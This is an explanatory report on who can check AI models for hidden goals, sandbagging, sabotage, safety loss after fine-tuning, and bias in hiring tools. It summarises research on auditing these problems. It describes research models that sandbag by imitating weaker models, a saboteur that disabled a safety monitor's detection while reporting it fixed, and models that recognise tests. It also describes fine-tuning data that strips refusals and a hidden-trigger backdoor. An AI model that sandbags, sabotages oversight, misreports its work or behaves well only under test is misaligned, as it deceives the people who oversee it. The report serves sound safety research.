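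Several of the successful "black-box" techniques require control over the raw text that a model receives, which a hosted service may not offer its customers. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. The average success rate was 22.2% on the hardest group of models in *AuditBench*, which were trained on example conversations and then given stronger training against confession. On these models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

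Rare behaviour is even harder to find from outside. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained Qwen models to encourage political violence or sabotage that would benefit one politician, but only when a user already held extreme views favouring that politician. The models did so about 70% of the time in such conversations. Five black-box techniques detected nothing, even when the auditors knew what kind of user would trigger the behaviour. When the auditors knew which politician the model favoured, the highest success rate was 17%.

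The loyalty was easier to find in the training data. Lamerton and Roger mixed the harmful examples with ordinary conversations and had another model rate how concerning 100 random samples were. When one example in eight was harmful, five of the seven samples with the highest rating were harmful. When only about one in 32 was harmful, one of the three samples with the highest rating was. These counts are small, and an attacker might disguise the examples better. Still, a provider that finds one such conversation in its data has a specific lead to follow, whereas an outside tester has to guess both the politician and the circumstances. Flattery, by contrast, appears in ordinary replies, so any customer has a fair chance of noticing it.

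### Underperforming on purpose

If a model deliberately did badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging, the capability scores in its system card would be misleading. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that the UK's AI Security Institute ran with other researchers. One group prepared five models. Two performed worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger, and the other three did not sandbag. The group also gave some models distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

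In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours and the weights, but they could not train the models. They relied mainly on reading outputs and trying different prompts. They classified one of the five models correctly. The only model they were confident enough to deploy, code-named Cedar, was a sandbagger. It had learned to imitate a real, weaker model, so its mistakes looked genuine. The auditors were also 95% sure that another model was sandbagging, but it was a small, honest model padded to look bigger. The contest's rules may have encouraged them to overstate that confidence.

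One piece of internal evidence did point to Cedar. The auditors had trained probes (simple classifiers that read activations) to recognise deception, and the readings for Cedar were high across many tests. But the probes also reacted to the distracting habits in other models, and the auditors didn't trust the readings enough to act on them.

In the second phase, the auditors could fine-tune the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance on that test, and the auditors changed their verdict. They finished with two correct classifications out of five. They ran out of time to try this on the other sandbagger's weak test, but the same method later raised that score by about 35 percentage points. An honest model also gained 10 points on one test after such training, so a jump in score isn't proof of sandbagging.

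Auditors can detect clumsy underperformance from outputs alone. In an easier practice round, where the models had learned from instructions to do badly, they caught one of two sandbaggers by reading transcripts, without accusing any honest model. The same approach failed against a skilful imitation of a weaker model. The contest involved only one team of auditors and ten models across both rounds, which is too few to estimate a general detection rate. The organisers also trained the sandbaggers directly to underperform, and a model that developed the tendency by itself might be easier or harder to catch.

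Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train a model on a few correct answers before measuring its capabilities, whether or not they suspect sandbagging. This avoids the need to detect sandbagging, but customers who can only send prompts can't do it because they can't train the model.

### What a clean audit is worth

Providers have the access that the winning teams had in the original game, but they don't know in advance whether a model has a hidden goal. Marks and colleagues gave their teams only one model, which did have a hidden goal, so the game did not measure how often auditors would wrongly report one in a model that had none. The model had also learned its goal from documents that described it in detail. A goal that developed by accident might have no such documents in the training data, or might come from a handful of examples among billions.

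The success rates of automated auditors show roughly how much a clean audit should reassure a provider. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden goal, and an audit would find such a goal 42% of the time and never raise a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance falls only to about 6%. With a single run that succeeds 13% of the time, it falls to about 9%. Real audits use more people and methods, so their detection rate may be much higher, but nobody knows what it is for goals that weren't deliberately planted.

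Anthropic has tested a lighter version of its own pre-release audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. One saboteur, asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, switched off the monitor's detection of misbehaviour and then reported that it had fixed the monitor. An automated auditor held thousands of test conversations with the models. A researcher then had two hours to review the results, and he classified all five models correctly.

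The automated auditor's report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had usually flagged the incriminating conversations involving the other two, but it left this evidence out of its summary. The researcher found it by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. A provider can therefore have the evidence in its own files and still miss it if nobody reads them. None of the saboteurs had learned to hide, and the audit would probably have been harder if they had.

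A provider's tests may also fail to resemble real use. Using a tool that reads activations, Anthropic found signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass an audit and misbehave afterwards. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) tried to make audits more realistic by giving an automated auditor instructions, tool definitions and code from real deployments. Their score for how hard the test conversations were to tell from real ones rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. Deployers hold much of that material, so a provider may need its customers' help to test convincingly for hidden goals.

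## Fine-tuning: when a customer's changes weaken the safeguards

An audit covers a model's weights as they were at the time, and customers often change them afterwards. In the furniture shop's chain, a contractor trains the model on old support conversations to improve its answers about chairs and deliveries. The contractor will probably test those answers, but is less likely to test whether the model still refuses to help with fraud. Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly found that models can refuse fewer harmful requests after this kind of training, even when nobody intended it.

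### The first experiments

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two then-current models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service, and they downloaded Llama's weights and trained it themselves. They tested the models on 330 harmful instructions covering 11 uses that the two companies prohibited, such as writing malware. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of replies that got a 5.

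Some of the researchers' training data was openly harmful, pairing dangerous requests with compliant answers. Another set had no harmful content but gave the model a new identity as a completely obedient assistant. They also used Alpaca and Dolly, two public datasets of ordinary instructions and helpful answers.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
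|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 identity-shifting examples (highest result) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because the researchers gave the models different standing instructions with each dataset. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20, and OpenAI's screening did not stop it. Every filter the researchers tried missed the identity-shifting examples, including a GPT-4 judge that had caught all 100 openly harmful examples.

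The increases for Alpaca and Dolly are smaller, but they matter more for the question of who can check, because a well-meaning customer, unlike an attacker, has no reason to suspect that anything went wrong. The altered models still did harmless tasks well, so the shop's chatbot would probably have passed the contractor's tests. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently more affected than other categories, so a short safety test about violence could have missed much of the damage.

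### Ordinary fine-tuning on newer models

Both of those models are long out of date. Tests on newer ones mostly show the same effect, but its size varies enormously. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary harmless data weakened refusals only modestly in small Llama and Qwen models. It also found that some datasets from earlier studies of harmless fine-tuning contained examples that content filters flag, so part of the earlier damage may have come from data that was not quite harmless. But the paper also showed that someone can design data that weakens refusals substantially without including any harmful content.

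Many of the recent comparisons come from medicine, because developers have published medical versions of well-known open models. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with two such versions. On a measure of unsafe responses to high-risk medical questions, the original scored 1.6, UltraMedical scored 61.2, and the other medical version scored 4.8. Both versions had medical training, so the subject alone cannot explain the difference, and the paper suggests that the training objective matters too.

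The loss of safety can be larger in a bigger model. On *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test that uses multi-turn conversations in Japanese, Qwen3-8B had a safety score of 5.60 and its medical version scored 4.50. The 32-billion-weight Qwen3 model scored 6.40 and its medical version scored 4.85.

A developer can easily overlook such a change. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a clinical assistant built by training a small Llama model on 8,000 doctor-patient conversations. After the training, the model's score on medical exam questions fell only slightly, from 52.5% to 50.6%, but the share of harmful requests it refused on HarmBench, a standard safety test, fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. It also began to explain how to make illegal drugs.

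Fine-tuning can change more than refusals. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compared Qwen3-8B with a medically tuned version. The tuned version was worse on every safety measure, including how it handled contradictions, and it amplified demographic bias. A customer who measured only refusals would have missed both problems.

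The results also conflict. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested models as controllers for a care robot and found that UltraMedical was consistently safer than the general model it came from. Three other medical families, Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe, were less safe than theirs. The two tests of UltraMedical used different tasks and may have used different versions of the model, so one result does not refute the other. Even so, a hospital cannot tell from published results whether medical fine-tuning has made its own model less safe, so somebody has to test that model.

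### Scores that change from run to run

A single test may not be enough, because repeating the same fine-tuning can produce a model with a different safety score. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained small Llama and Mistral models on Alpaca and Dolly. They repeated each run five times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. They gave every model 440 unsafe requests and measured the share it fulfilled.

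Fine-tuning made all these models more harmful, but by different amounts. In the most extreme case, Llama models fine-tuned with four passes over the Dolly data fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests, a gap of about 40 requests. Even a single model could respond to the same request in opposite ways. When asked for abuse aimed at Asian students, one model criticized the request on one attempt and wrote racist remarks on another.

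Variation on this scale is too small to hide a fall like the clinical assistant's, of almost 30 percentage points, but it could easily hide the effect of a modest repair or make a useless one look successful. A modifier therefore needs to test both the old and new models several times, and ideally repeat the training several times too, which a small contractor may not want to pay for.

To find out why safety fell, Fraser and colleagues also had the Llama model answer the Dolly and Alpaca questions and then trained it on its own answers. Safety fell far less than it had with the human-written answers, so the new content seems to cause most of the drop. If that holds for other models, a contractor has more reason to retest when its support conversations sound nothing like what the original model would write.

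### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning on one narrow task can also change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues described this effect, called emergent misalignment, in 2025. After they trained models to write insecure code, the models also misbehaved on unrelated questions. The effect did not appear when the training data presented the insecure code as educational.

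Later studies suggest that emergent misalignment is far from universal. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. It was concentrated in DeepSeek and Qwen models with more than 200 billion weights, and it tended to be more severe in larger models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites another study of open models in which well under 1% of answers were misaligned after training, though that was about ten times the rate before training. A contractor that trains a small model is probably at less risk from this effect than a company that trains a very large one, but fine-tuning may still remove some of the small model's refusals.

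Researchers also disagree about how to measure emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) points out that most studies reuse the original evaluation method, whose results depend on a small set of questions, the model that judges the answers and the cut-off for a bad answer. Such tests can also count a loss of ability as misalignment. The paper's own benchmark measures eight kinds of misbehaviour in a model before and after fine-tuning. In tests on eight models and 13 datasets, models that misbehaved at similar overall rates could do so in very different ways.

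A firm that has fine-tuned a model on code will naturally test it on code, but the misbehaviour may appear in advice about money or relationships. The firm also needs to ask the model questions from well outside its business and compare the answers with the original model's.

### Why tests of the original model cannot settle the matter

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that black-box tests, however many a provider runs, cannot guarantee that a model will stay safe after customers fine-tune it.

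Let O be a set of forbidden pairs, each consisting of an input x and an output y, such as a request for bomb-making instructions and a reply that gives them. A model f has static alignment if it never responds to x with y for any pair in O, so f(x) ≠ y. Given some training data V, the model has post-update alignment if it still avoids every forbidden pair after one gradient step of any size on V. In a gradient step, the basic unit of training, the training program measures how the model's error depends on each weight, then moves every weight in the direction that reduces the error.

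The theorem covers any non-empty choice of O and V, subject to some mild technical conditions. It has two parts:

- Static alignment does not imply post-update alignment.
- No black-box test can certify post-update alignment, even with unlimited queries.

A toy model with two weights shows why. Let f(x) = w₂·w₁·x. Model A has the weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1, and model B has w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1. The product is 1 in both cases, so both models return their input unchanged, and no set of inputs could tell them apart.

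We now train each model for one step on a single example, x = 1 with the correct answer y = 1.1. The loss, which measures the error, is ½(f − y)², and the step size is 0.1. Both models output f = 1, so f − y is −0.1. The gradient is (f − y)·w₂·x for w₁ and (f − y)·w₁·x for w₂. The update subtracts 0.1 times each weight's gradient from that weight.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights before (w₁, w₂) | 1, 1 | 10, 0.1 |
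| Gradients (w₁, w₂) | −0.1, −0.1 | −0.01, −1 |
| Weights after (w₁, w₂) | 1.01, 1.01 | 10.001, 0.2 |
| Output for x = 1 | 1.0201 | 2.0002 |

Model A's output moves slightly towards 1.1, as intended. Model B's overshoots to about 2.00, because the large w₁ produces a large gradient for w₂, and the update doubles w₂. Suppose any output above 1.5 for the input 1 is forbidden. Both models were within this limit before training, and so was the training example, yet model B exceeds it after one step. With starting weights of 100 and 0.01, the output would have jumped to about 101.

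The two-weight model's outputs depend on the product of its weights, but its response to training depends on each weight separately. Black-box tests reveal only the product. The general proof uses the same property in a larger network by inserting a matrix and its inverse between two layers. These cancel, so the outputs stay the same, but the choice of matrix changes the effect of the next gradient step. The two-weight model can only overshoot upwards on this example, but Bakman and colleagues show that with at least two hidden units between the layers, a suitable matrix can make the updated model give any chosen forbidden answer. They also prove that the number of hidden forbidden behaviours can grow in proportion to the number of hidden weights.

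They then trained fragile versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, which behaved well until someone updated them. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the fragile Llama gave safe replies 95.4% of the time. After one gradient step on 32 harmless Alpaca examples, this fell to 8.5%. The ordinary Llama went from 97.5% to 97.3% after the same step. Other Alpaca examples had a similar effect on the fragile model, but a step on school mathematics problems only lowered the rate to 92.3%.

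Bakman and colleagues made these models fragile deliberately and do not claim that ordinary training has such an extreme effect. They think milder forms may occur naturally, for example after many harmless updates. The fragile language models also produced slightly different outputs from the originals, so a broad enough test might in principle have exposed them. But whoever builds such a model can train it to pass any fixed benchmark.

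The theorem limits what anyone can learn from outside the original model. A tester who has the weights can still run the update on a copy and test the result. In the toy case, anyone who saw the numbers 10 and 0.1 and knew the training example could have predicted the problem. A model provider has the weights but usually doesn't know what data its customers will use.

### When the provider runs the training

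Some customers fine-tune a model through the provider's service. They upload examples, the provider trains the model on its own servers, and the customers get access to the new version without receiving the weights. The provider therefore has the examples, the original model and the new version before anyone can use the new version.

According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company tests each fine-tuned model in 13 categories, such as self-harm, violence and instructions for illegal acts, each with a pass mark. If too many answers fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories it failed. Microsoft has described similar checks for its Azure cloud service. It screens the training data, stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity, and tests the finished model before the customer can deploy it.

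Fraser and colleagues found signs that such checks help. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service on the same public datasets, the tuned models fulfilled fewer unsafe requests on average than the original, the opposite of what had happened with the open models. They couldn't tell why, because OpenAI doesn't disclose everything it does during or after training. However, a few of the tuned models' answers to unsafe requests contained threats or sexual insults of a kind that the original had not produced.

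OpenAI still advises customers to run their own evaluations, since its 13 categories cannot cover every use. None of them tests whether the furniture shop's chatbot invents a refund policy, for example. But a provider's monitoring system may flag a customer that repeats the general safety tests, because checking for unsafe answers can look much like seeking them. Partway through Fraser and colleagues' experiment, OpenAI warned them that it had flagged their account for political campaigning. The cause was almost certainly a group of ten test questions about promoting political beliefs, which they had to leave out of the remaining runs.

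Customers also cannot see when the provider's test changes. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a dataset that had once produced a passing model now produced a failing one, with the same seed and settings. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again. This is one customer's account, but it shows why a customer may be unable to tell whether a failed check means a less safe model or a faulty test.

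Deliberate attacks are harder to catch than accidents with obvious symptoms. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes an AI auditor built for providers that run fine-tuning services. It could read the training data, question the model before and after training, and run safety tests adapted to what it found. The researchers tested it on eight attacks and five harmless fine-tunes of OpenAI models. They set the threshold so that the auditor wrongly flagged harmless models 1% of the time.

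The auditor detected 1.4% of the attacks when it could only question the models, 19.4% when it could only run a standard safety test, and 23.1% when it could only read the training data. With all its tools, it detected 56.2%. The auditor learned from the training data what to ask the models, such as a request in a code that only the altered model understood. These results are strong evidence that black-box testing alone will miss most deliberate attacks, although adding tools did not always improve detection.

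The 1% false-alarm rate is much less certain than it looks, because it reflects a single mistake in 100 audits of only five harmless models. Even if the rate is accurate, it would create a lot of work. If a provider received 10,000 fine-tuning jobs and ten were malicious, the auditor would catch five or six of those and wrongly flag about 100 others. The furniture contractor's case involves a subtle, accidental loss of safety in a harmless job, which Egler and colleagues say remains a challenge.

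Less fine-tuning will pass through OpenAI's checks. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning platform to new customers in May 2026, and remaining customers can start new jobs only until January 6, 2027. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o will stop working on January 14, when OpenAI retires the underlying models. Customers that still want a fine-tuned model will need another provider's service or downloaded weights. Either way, they will need to test the new model, because results from the old one will not carry over.

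### When the customer downloads the weights

After a customer downloads a model and fine-tunes it, the provider can't see the training data, and can see the new model only if the customer publishes it, which some never do. Even the published versions can be too numerous to track, as with Alibaba's Qwen models.

A provider can fine-tune copies of a model before release to see what might go wrong, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Such trials give some idea of how easily the safeguards weaken, but they cover only the data the provider thinks to try. They cannot include data that doesn't exist yet, such as the support conversations a furniture shop will record next year.

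| What a check would use | Training on the provider's servers | Training on downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| The new training data | Provider and modifier | Modifier |
| The original model | Provider; modifier can query it | Provider and modifier |
| The fine-tuned model | Provider; modifier can query it | Modifier, unless it shares the model |
| The provider's private safety tests | Provider | Provider |
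| Knowledge of how the model will be used | Mainly the modifier and its clients | Mainly the modifier and its clients |

Someone who fine-tunes downloaded weights thus has the fine-tuning data and both versions of the model, which is everything that Egler and colleagues gave their auditor. They can also inspect the model's internals, which that auditor could not. But they often lack the tests that the provider ran on the original model, especially the private ones for dangerous capabilities. They may also lack a usable baseline, because a refusal rate in a system card is a poor comparison if the provider used different instructions, settings or judges.

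The modifier can make its own baseline by running a public test on the original and modified models under identical conditions. This requires some skill and computing power, but nobody's permission. A modifier that works with downloaded weights is therefore usually the only party able to check the new model's ordinary refusals before anyone uses it, and when it skips this check, the reason is mostly cost or neglect. To check for dangerous capabilities, it would need the provider or a government institute to share the tests or run them on its behalf.

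The shop can check less than its contractor can. It can test the finished chatbot, but it may have neither the original model nor the training data, and it may not know that anyone fine-tuned the model. It could ask the contractor for test results from before and after fine-tuning. The amount of compute used is a poor guide to when such results are necessary, since Qi and colleagues needed only five gradient steps to raise Llama 2's harmfulness rate to 50%. The EU nevertheless uses a compute threshold to decide when someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties.

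"Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!" suggests that the licences of open models could require modified versions to pass safety tests before release. It acknowledges that such terms are hard to monitor and enforce. A dishonest modifier could also pass the tests by hiding harmful behaviour behind a trigger. In one of the paper's experiments, a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with a hidden trigger had a harmfulness rate of 4.2% on ordinary test questions and 63.3% when the trigger was added.

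### Defences and repairs

If safeguards survived whatever customers did to the model, nobody would need to check each new version. Several groups have tried to train models so that later training cannot easily remove their refusals. Only the provider can build this in before release. Bakman and colleagues describe several such defences, including one that Tamirisa and colleagues published in 2025. Qi and another team then found that attackers could get around these defences by adapting their methods. A safeguard that fails against a determined attacker might still protect a careless customer, but this is weaker protection than tamper resistance.

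Other defences are applied during fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues mixed examples of proper refusals into the training data. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 5.5% before fine-tuning. It rose to 31.8% after training on the Alpaca dataset alone, and to 19.7% when 500 refusal examples were added. Using 1,000 examples didn't help further, and the rate was 22.1%. A provider can require this mixing when customers fine-tune on its servers, but can only recommend it to those who download the weights.

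*RefusalGuard* (2026) instead restricts training to minimize changes to the model's internal activity associated with refusing. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained on medical questions, the usual method substantially weakened refusals, while RefusalGuard kept refusal rates high. The usual method did slightly better on the medical questions, so a customer that looks only at performance has a small incentive to choose the less safe method.

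Emergent misalignment may have an easier remedy. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models usually learned their task before they began to misbehave. Stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept more than 90% of the improvement on the task. Customers of closed services may not have access to intermediate versions of the model, but they could use a lower learning rate, which makes each training step smaller. Lowering the rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

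However, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* notes that early stopping removed the misbehaviour from one model but only suppressed it in another. The paper also cites research on three defences that companies use in production. All three reduced the misbehaviour, but some of what remained appeared only in particular contexts, including harmless prompts. A modifier could apply one of these defences, run its usual tests and get a score that overstates the model's safety.

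A model can also be repaired after fine-tuning. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) proposes a patch that requires no further training and tests it on fine-tuned models published by other people, but does not claim that it restores safety completely. For the clinical assistant in *SafeTune*, a repair that adjusted the weights directly raised refusals on HarmBench from 57.5% to 72.0%, recovering about half of what the model had lost, with almost no effect on its medical score. A second method raised refusals only to 60.0% and worsened results on another safety test. In a separate run that applied the weight adjustment at full strength without calibration, refusals fell to 13.5% and the medical score to 20.7%. A modifier that installed this repair without retesting would therefore have released a worse model than the one it started with.

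## Bias in hiring: a tool used on one employer's applicants

A customer can change what an AI system does without changing the model. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool to screen job applications. The tool has passed an assessment for one purpose, ranking candidates for entry-level shop jobs. Schnurr describes four later changes, each of which could affect who gets an interview, and asks whether each is large enough to require a new assessment.

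| Change | Who makes it | How it could affect selection |
|---|---|---|
| The tool screens applicants for every job, not only entry-level ones | Retailer | Criteria that suit shop work may undervalue other careers, which may be more common in some groups |
| The model is retrained on the last 12 months of applications | Retailer | Accuracy may shift between demographic groups |
| The scoring weights change and the shortlist cut-off falls | Retailer, through the vendor's settings page | Applicants just below the old cut-off now get through |
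| A newer general-purpose model replaces the one inside the tool | Vendor | The same résumé may get a different score |

The vendor is the system provider here, and the underlying model may come from a third company. If that company serves the model over a network, it may receive the résumés and could notice that accountants are now applying as well as cashiers. It would not see the cut-off, which the vendor's software applies after the model produces its output. When the vendor changes models, the model provider knows about the switch but not how it changed the retailer's shortlist.

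The cut-off score alone can determine whether a hiring tool looks fair. Under the four-fifths rule, a long-standing US guideline, a group's selection rate is a sign of possible discrimination if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. If two groups' scores follow bell curves with averages of 60 and 57 and a standard deviation of 10, the same tool can meet this guideline at a low cut-off and fail it at a high one.

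| Cut-off | First group selected | Second group selected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 15.9% | 9.7% | 0.61 |
| 60 | 50.0% | 38.2% | 0.76 |
| 50 | 84.1% | 75.8% | 0.90 |

The model and the applicants are the same in every row, but the tool meets the guideline only at the lowest cut-off. A model provider that knew every score would still need the retailer's settings to calculate the ratio.

In Schnurr's main example, the retailer makes a bigger change by starting to use the tool to choose employees for promotion and giving it performance reviews, attendance records and videos. This would probably make the retailer the tool's legal "provider" under the EU AI Act. In another example, a company has no screening tool, but its recruiters use a general chat assistant to summarise and compare CVs. The assistant's maker may not know that its product is influencing hiring decisions.

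### Résumés that differ only in the name

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested how much a model's bias depends on an employer's circumstances. They took 111 real information technology résumés, changed the names to suggest a Black or White, male or female candidate, and asked each model whether to interview the person. In every test, they also instructed the model not to discriminate, using one of four wordings.

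The commercial models included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all since replaced by newer versions. The researchers also tested four open-weight models from Google's Gemma family and the French company Mistral. With simple instructions, the warnings against discrimination worked, and the racial gap in interview rates was below 2 percentage points in all four open-weight models.

The researchers then added an employer's name, location and a description of its culture, taken from its public careers page. When the employer was Meta and the models answered only yes or no, the three commercial models showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points, and Mistral's gap rose from 2 points to 11. The largest gap across the main results was 12 points. All the gaps favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, so an audit that tested only for the opposite bias would have missed them.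 Meta's page included language about diversity, but removing it made little difference.

The gaps also depended on the instructions. In the Meta test, the racial gap disappeared when the commercial models had to explain their reasoning first, but returned when they were also told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. A recruiter would not have noticed the bias by reading the explanations. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic signal was different, and it never mentioned race or gender in its reasoning.

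No one can predict the gap at a particular employer from these figures. Karvonen and Marks mostly left out detailed job descriptions, which a real screening tool would normally have, and they did not test for age or disability bias. They also cite a larger study by An and colleagues that included job descriptions and found gaps of only 1 to 2 points.

A general bias benchmark in a system card is further removed from hiring. Anthropic, for example, has reported results on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about short scenes. Some scenes don't contain enough information to answer the question, and the test measures whether the model says so or relies on a stereotype. A good result is useful evidence about stereotyping, but the test can't produce a selection rate because it has no shortlist or cut-off.

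A model provider could run a more realistic test before release, since careers pages are public and Karvonen and Marks needed only ordinary access to the commercial models. But the provider usually doesn't know which combination of instructions, company details and selectivity a particular customer will use, and the bias depended on that combination in ways the researchers could not predict.

Other researchers have looked beyond names. A tool could ignore them completely and still reward polished formatting or choose the wrong people. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) tests changes to a résumé's presentation that leave the candidate's competence the same. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) addresses whether a tool's choices reflect candidates' suitability for the job.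 *PopResume* (2026) uses résumés designed to represent the population, which helps when an employer's own applicants are too few or too similar.

### A repair that requires the weights

Since warnings in the instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks tried changing the open-weight models' activations. They gave each model invented examples that differed by race or gender and compared its average activations for the two groups. The difference gave them a direction associated with that attribute. While the model read a résumé, they moved each activation to the midpoint along that direction. For one attribute, the calculation is:

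v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the original activation, u is the direction (scaled to length 1), v·u is the activation's position along u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If the groups average 3 and 1, b is 2, and every activation ends up at 2 along u. The rest of the activation stays the same.

The remaining gaps were typically under 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The repair also worked when the researchers removed the names and signalled race through membership of a college alumni group, such as one for Morehouse, a historically Black college. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

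The model provider can make this repair, but a retailer that rents a hosted tool can't. The provider doesn't need data from the retailer's applicants, since the directions came from invented examples. Someone still has to test the repaired model with the retailer's instructions and settings.

### How many applicants a check needs

Even an employer with complete records may have too few applicants to find a serious problem. Suppose a tool selects 30% of one group and 20% of another. The ratio is 0.67, well below the four-fifths guideline. To judge whether chance could explain the gap, a statistician would divide it by its standard error, the amount by which such gaps typically vary by chance:

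z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the overall selection rate of 25%. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is above 1.96, because chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time.

| Applicants in each group | Standard error | z | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
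|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.061 | 1.6 | About 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.019 | 5.2 | Less than one in a million |

The small employer's test is too weak to show that its tool is fair. If the true rates were 30% and 20%, a test with 100 applicants per group would find a significant difference only about 37% of the time, which falls short of verification as defined earlier. The employer would need about 290 applicants per group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

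The four-fifths ratio alone doesn't solve the problem. If a tool's true selection rate were 25% for both groups, the ratio would still fall below 0.8 by chance in about a third of samples this small. The employer could wait for more applicants, but the vendor might replace the underlying model in the meantime, and the records would then cover two different tools.

A vendor that combined records from ten such employers would have 1,000 applicants per group and could easily detect a fault they all shared. But combining records can hide a fault at one employer. Suppose nine employers select 30% of both groups, while the tenth has changed the tool's settings and selects 30% of one group and 10% of the other. The combined rates are 30% and 28%, and z is only about 1.0. The tenth employer's records alone give a z of about 3.5. The vendor therefore needs to check each employer separately as well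 as all of them together.

Small employers can also use a replay test, described in *Workday Case Shows Auditing AI Hiring Tools Is Crucial* (2025), which reruns past applications after changing only the candidate's race, gender or age. Suppose an employer runs 100 résumés twice and ten decisions change, all in favour of the same group. If each change were equally likely to favour either group, all ten would go the same way only about once in 500 tests. The test needs fewer applicants than one that compares different people, because it compares each résumé with an altered copy of itself.

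A replay test, which compares two copies of an application that differ in one detail, detects only the effect of that detail. A tool that marked people down for gaps in employment would treat both copies alike, yet it might reject people who had taken medical leave more often. To find this bias, the employer needs real results for different groups. To run the replay test, it also needs the vendor's permission to submit altered applications.

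### Workday and the missing records

A US lawsuit, *Mobley v. Workday*, shows how hard it can be to bring those results together. Workday sells recruiting software, and Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. According to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (Columbus' BIN 1230, 2026), he says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's AI tools and was rejected each time. He and other applicants allege that the tools disadvantage Black people, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. Workday denies wrongdoing. It says its tools assess qualifications and its customers control whom they reject.

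One of the disputed features, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job advertisement and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Each customer can switch it off. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) let people over 40 join the age claim together. To win on disparate impact, which does not require proof that anyone meant to discriminate, they must show three things:

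- a significant disparity between age groups
- the specific practice they are challenging
- a causal link between the two

Sample size should not be an obstacle. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024. But in May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that the plaintiffs had not shown Workday had a legal right to obtain the data on demand. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) attributes the outcome largely to Workday's contract, which makes each employer the owner of its data. Under the contract, Workday also stores each customer's data separately.

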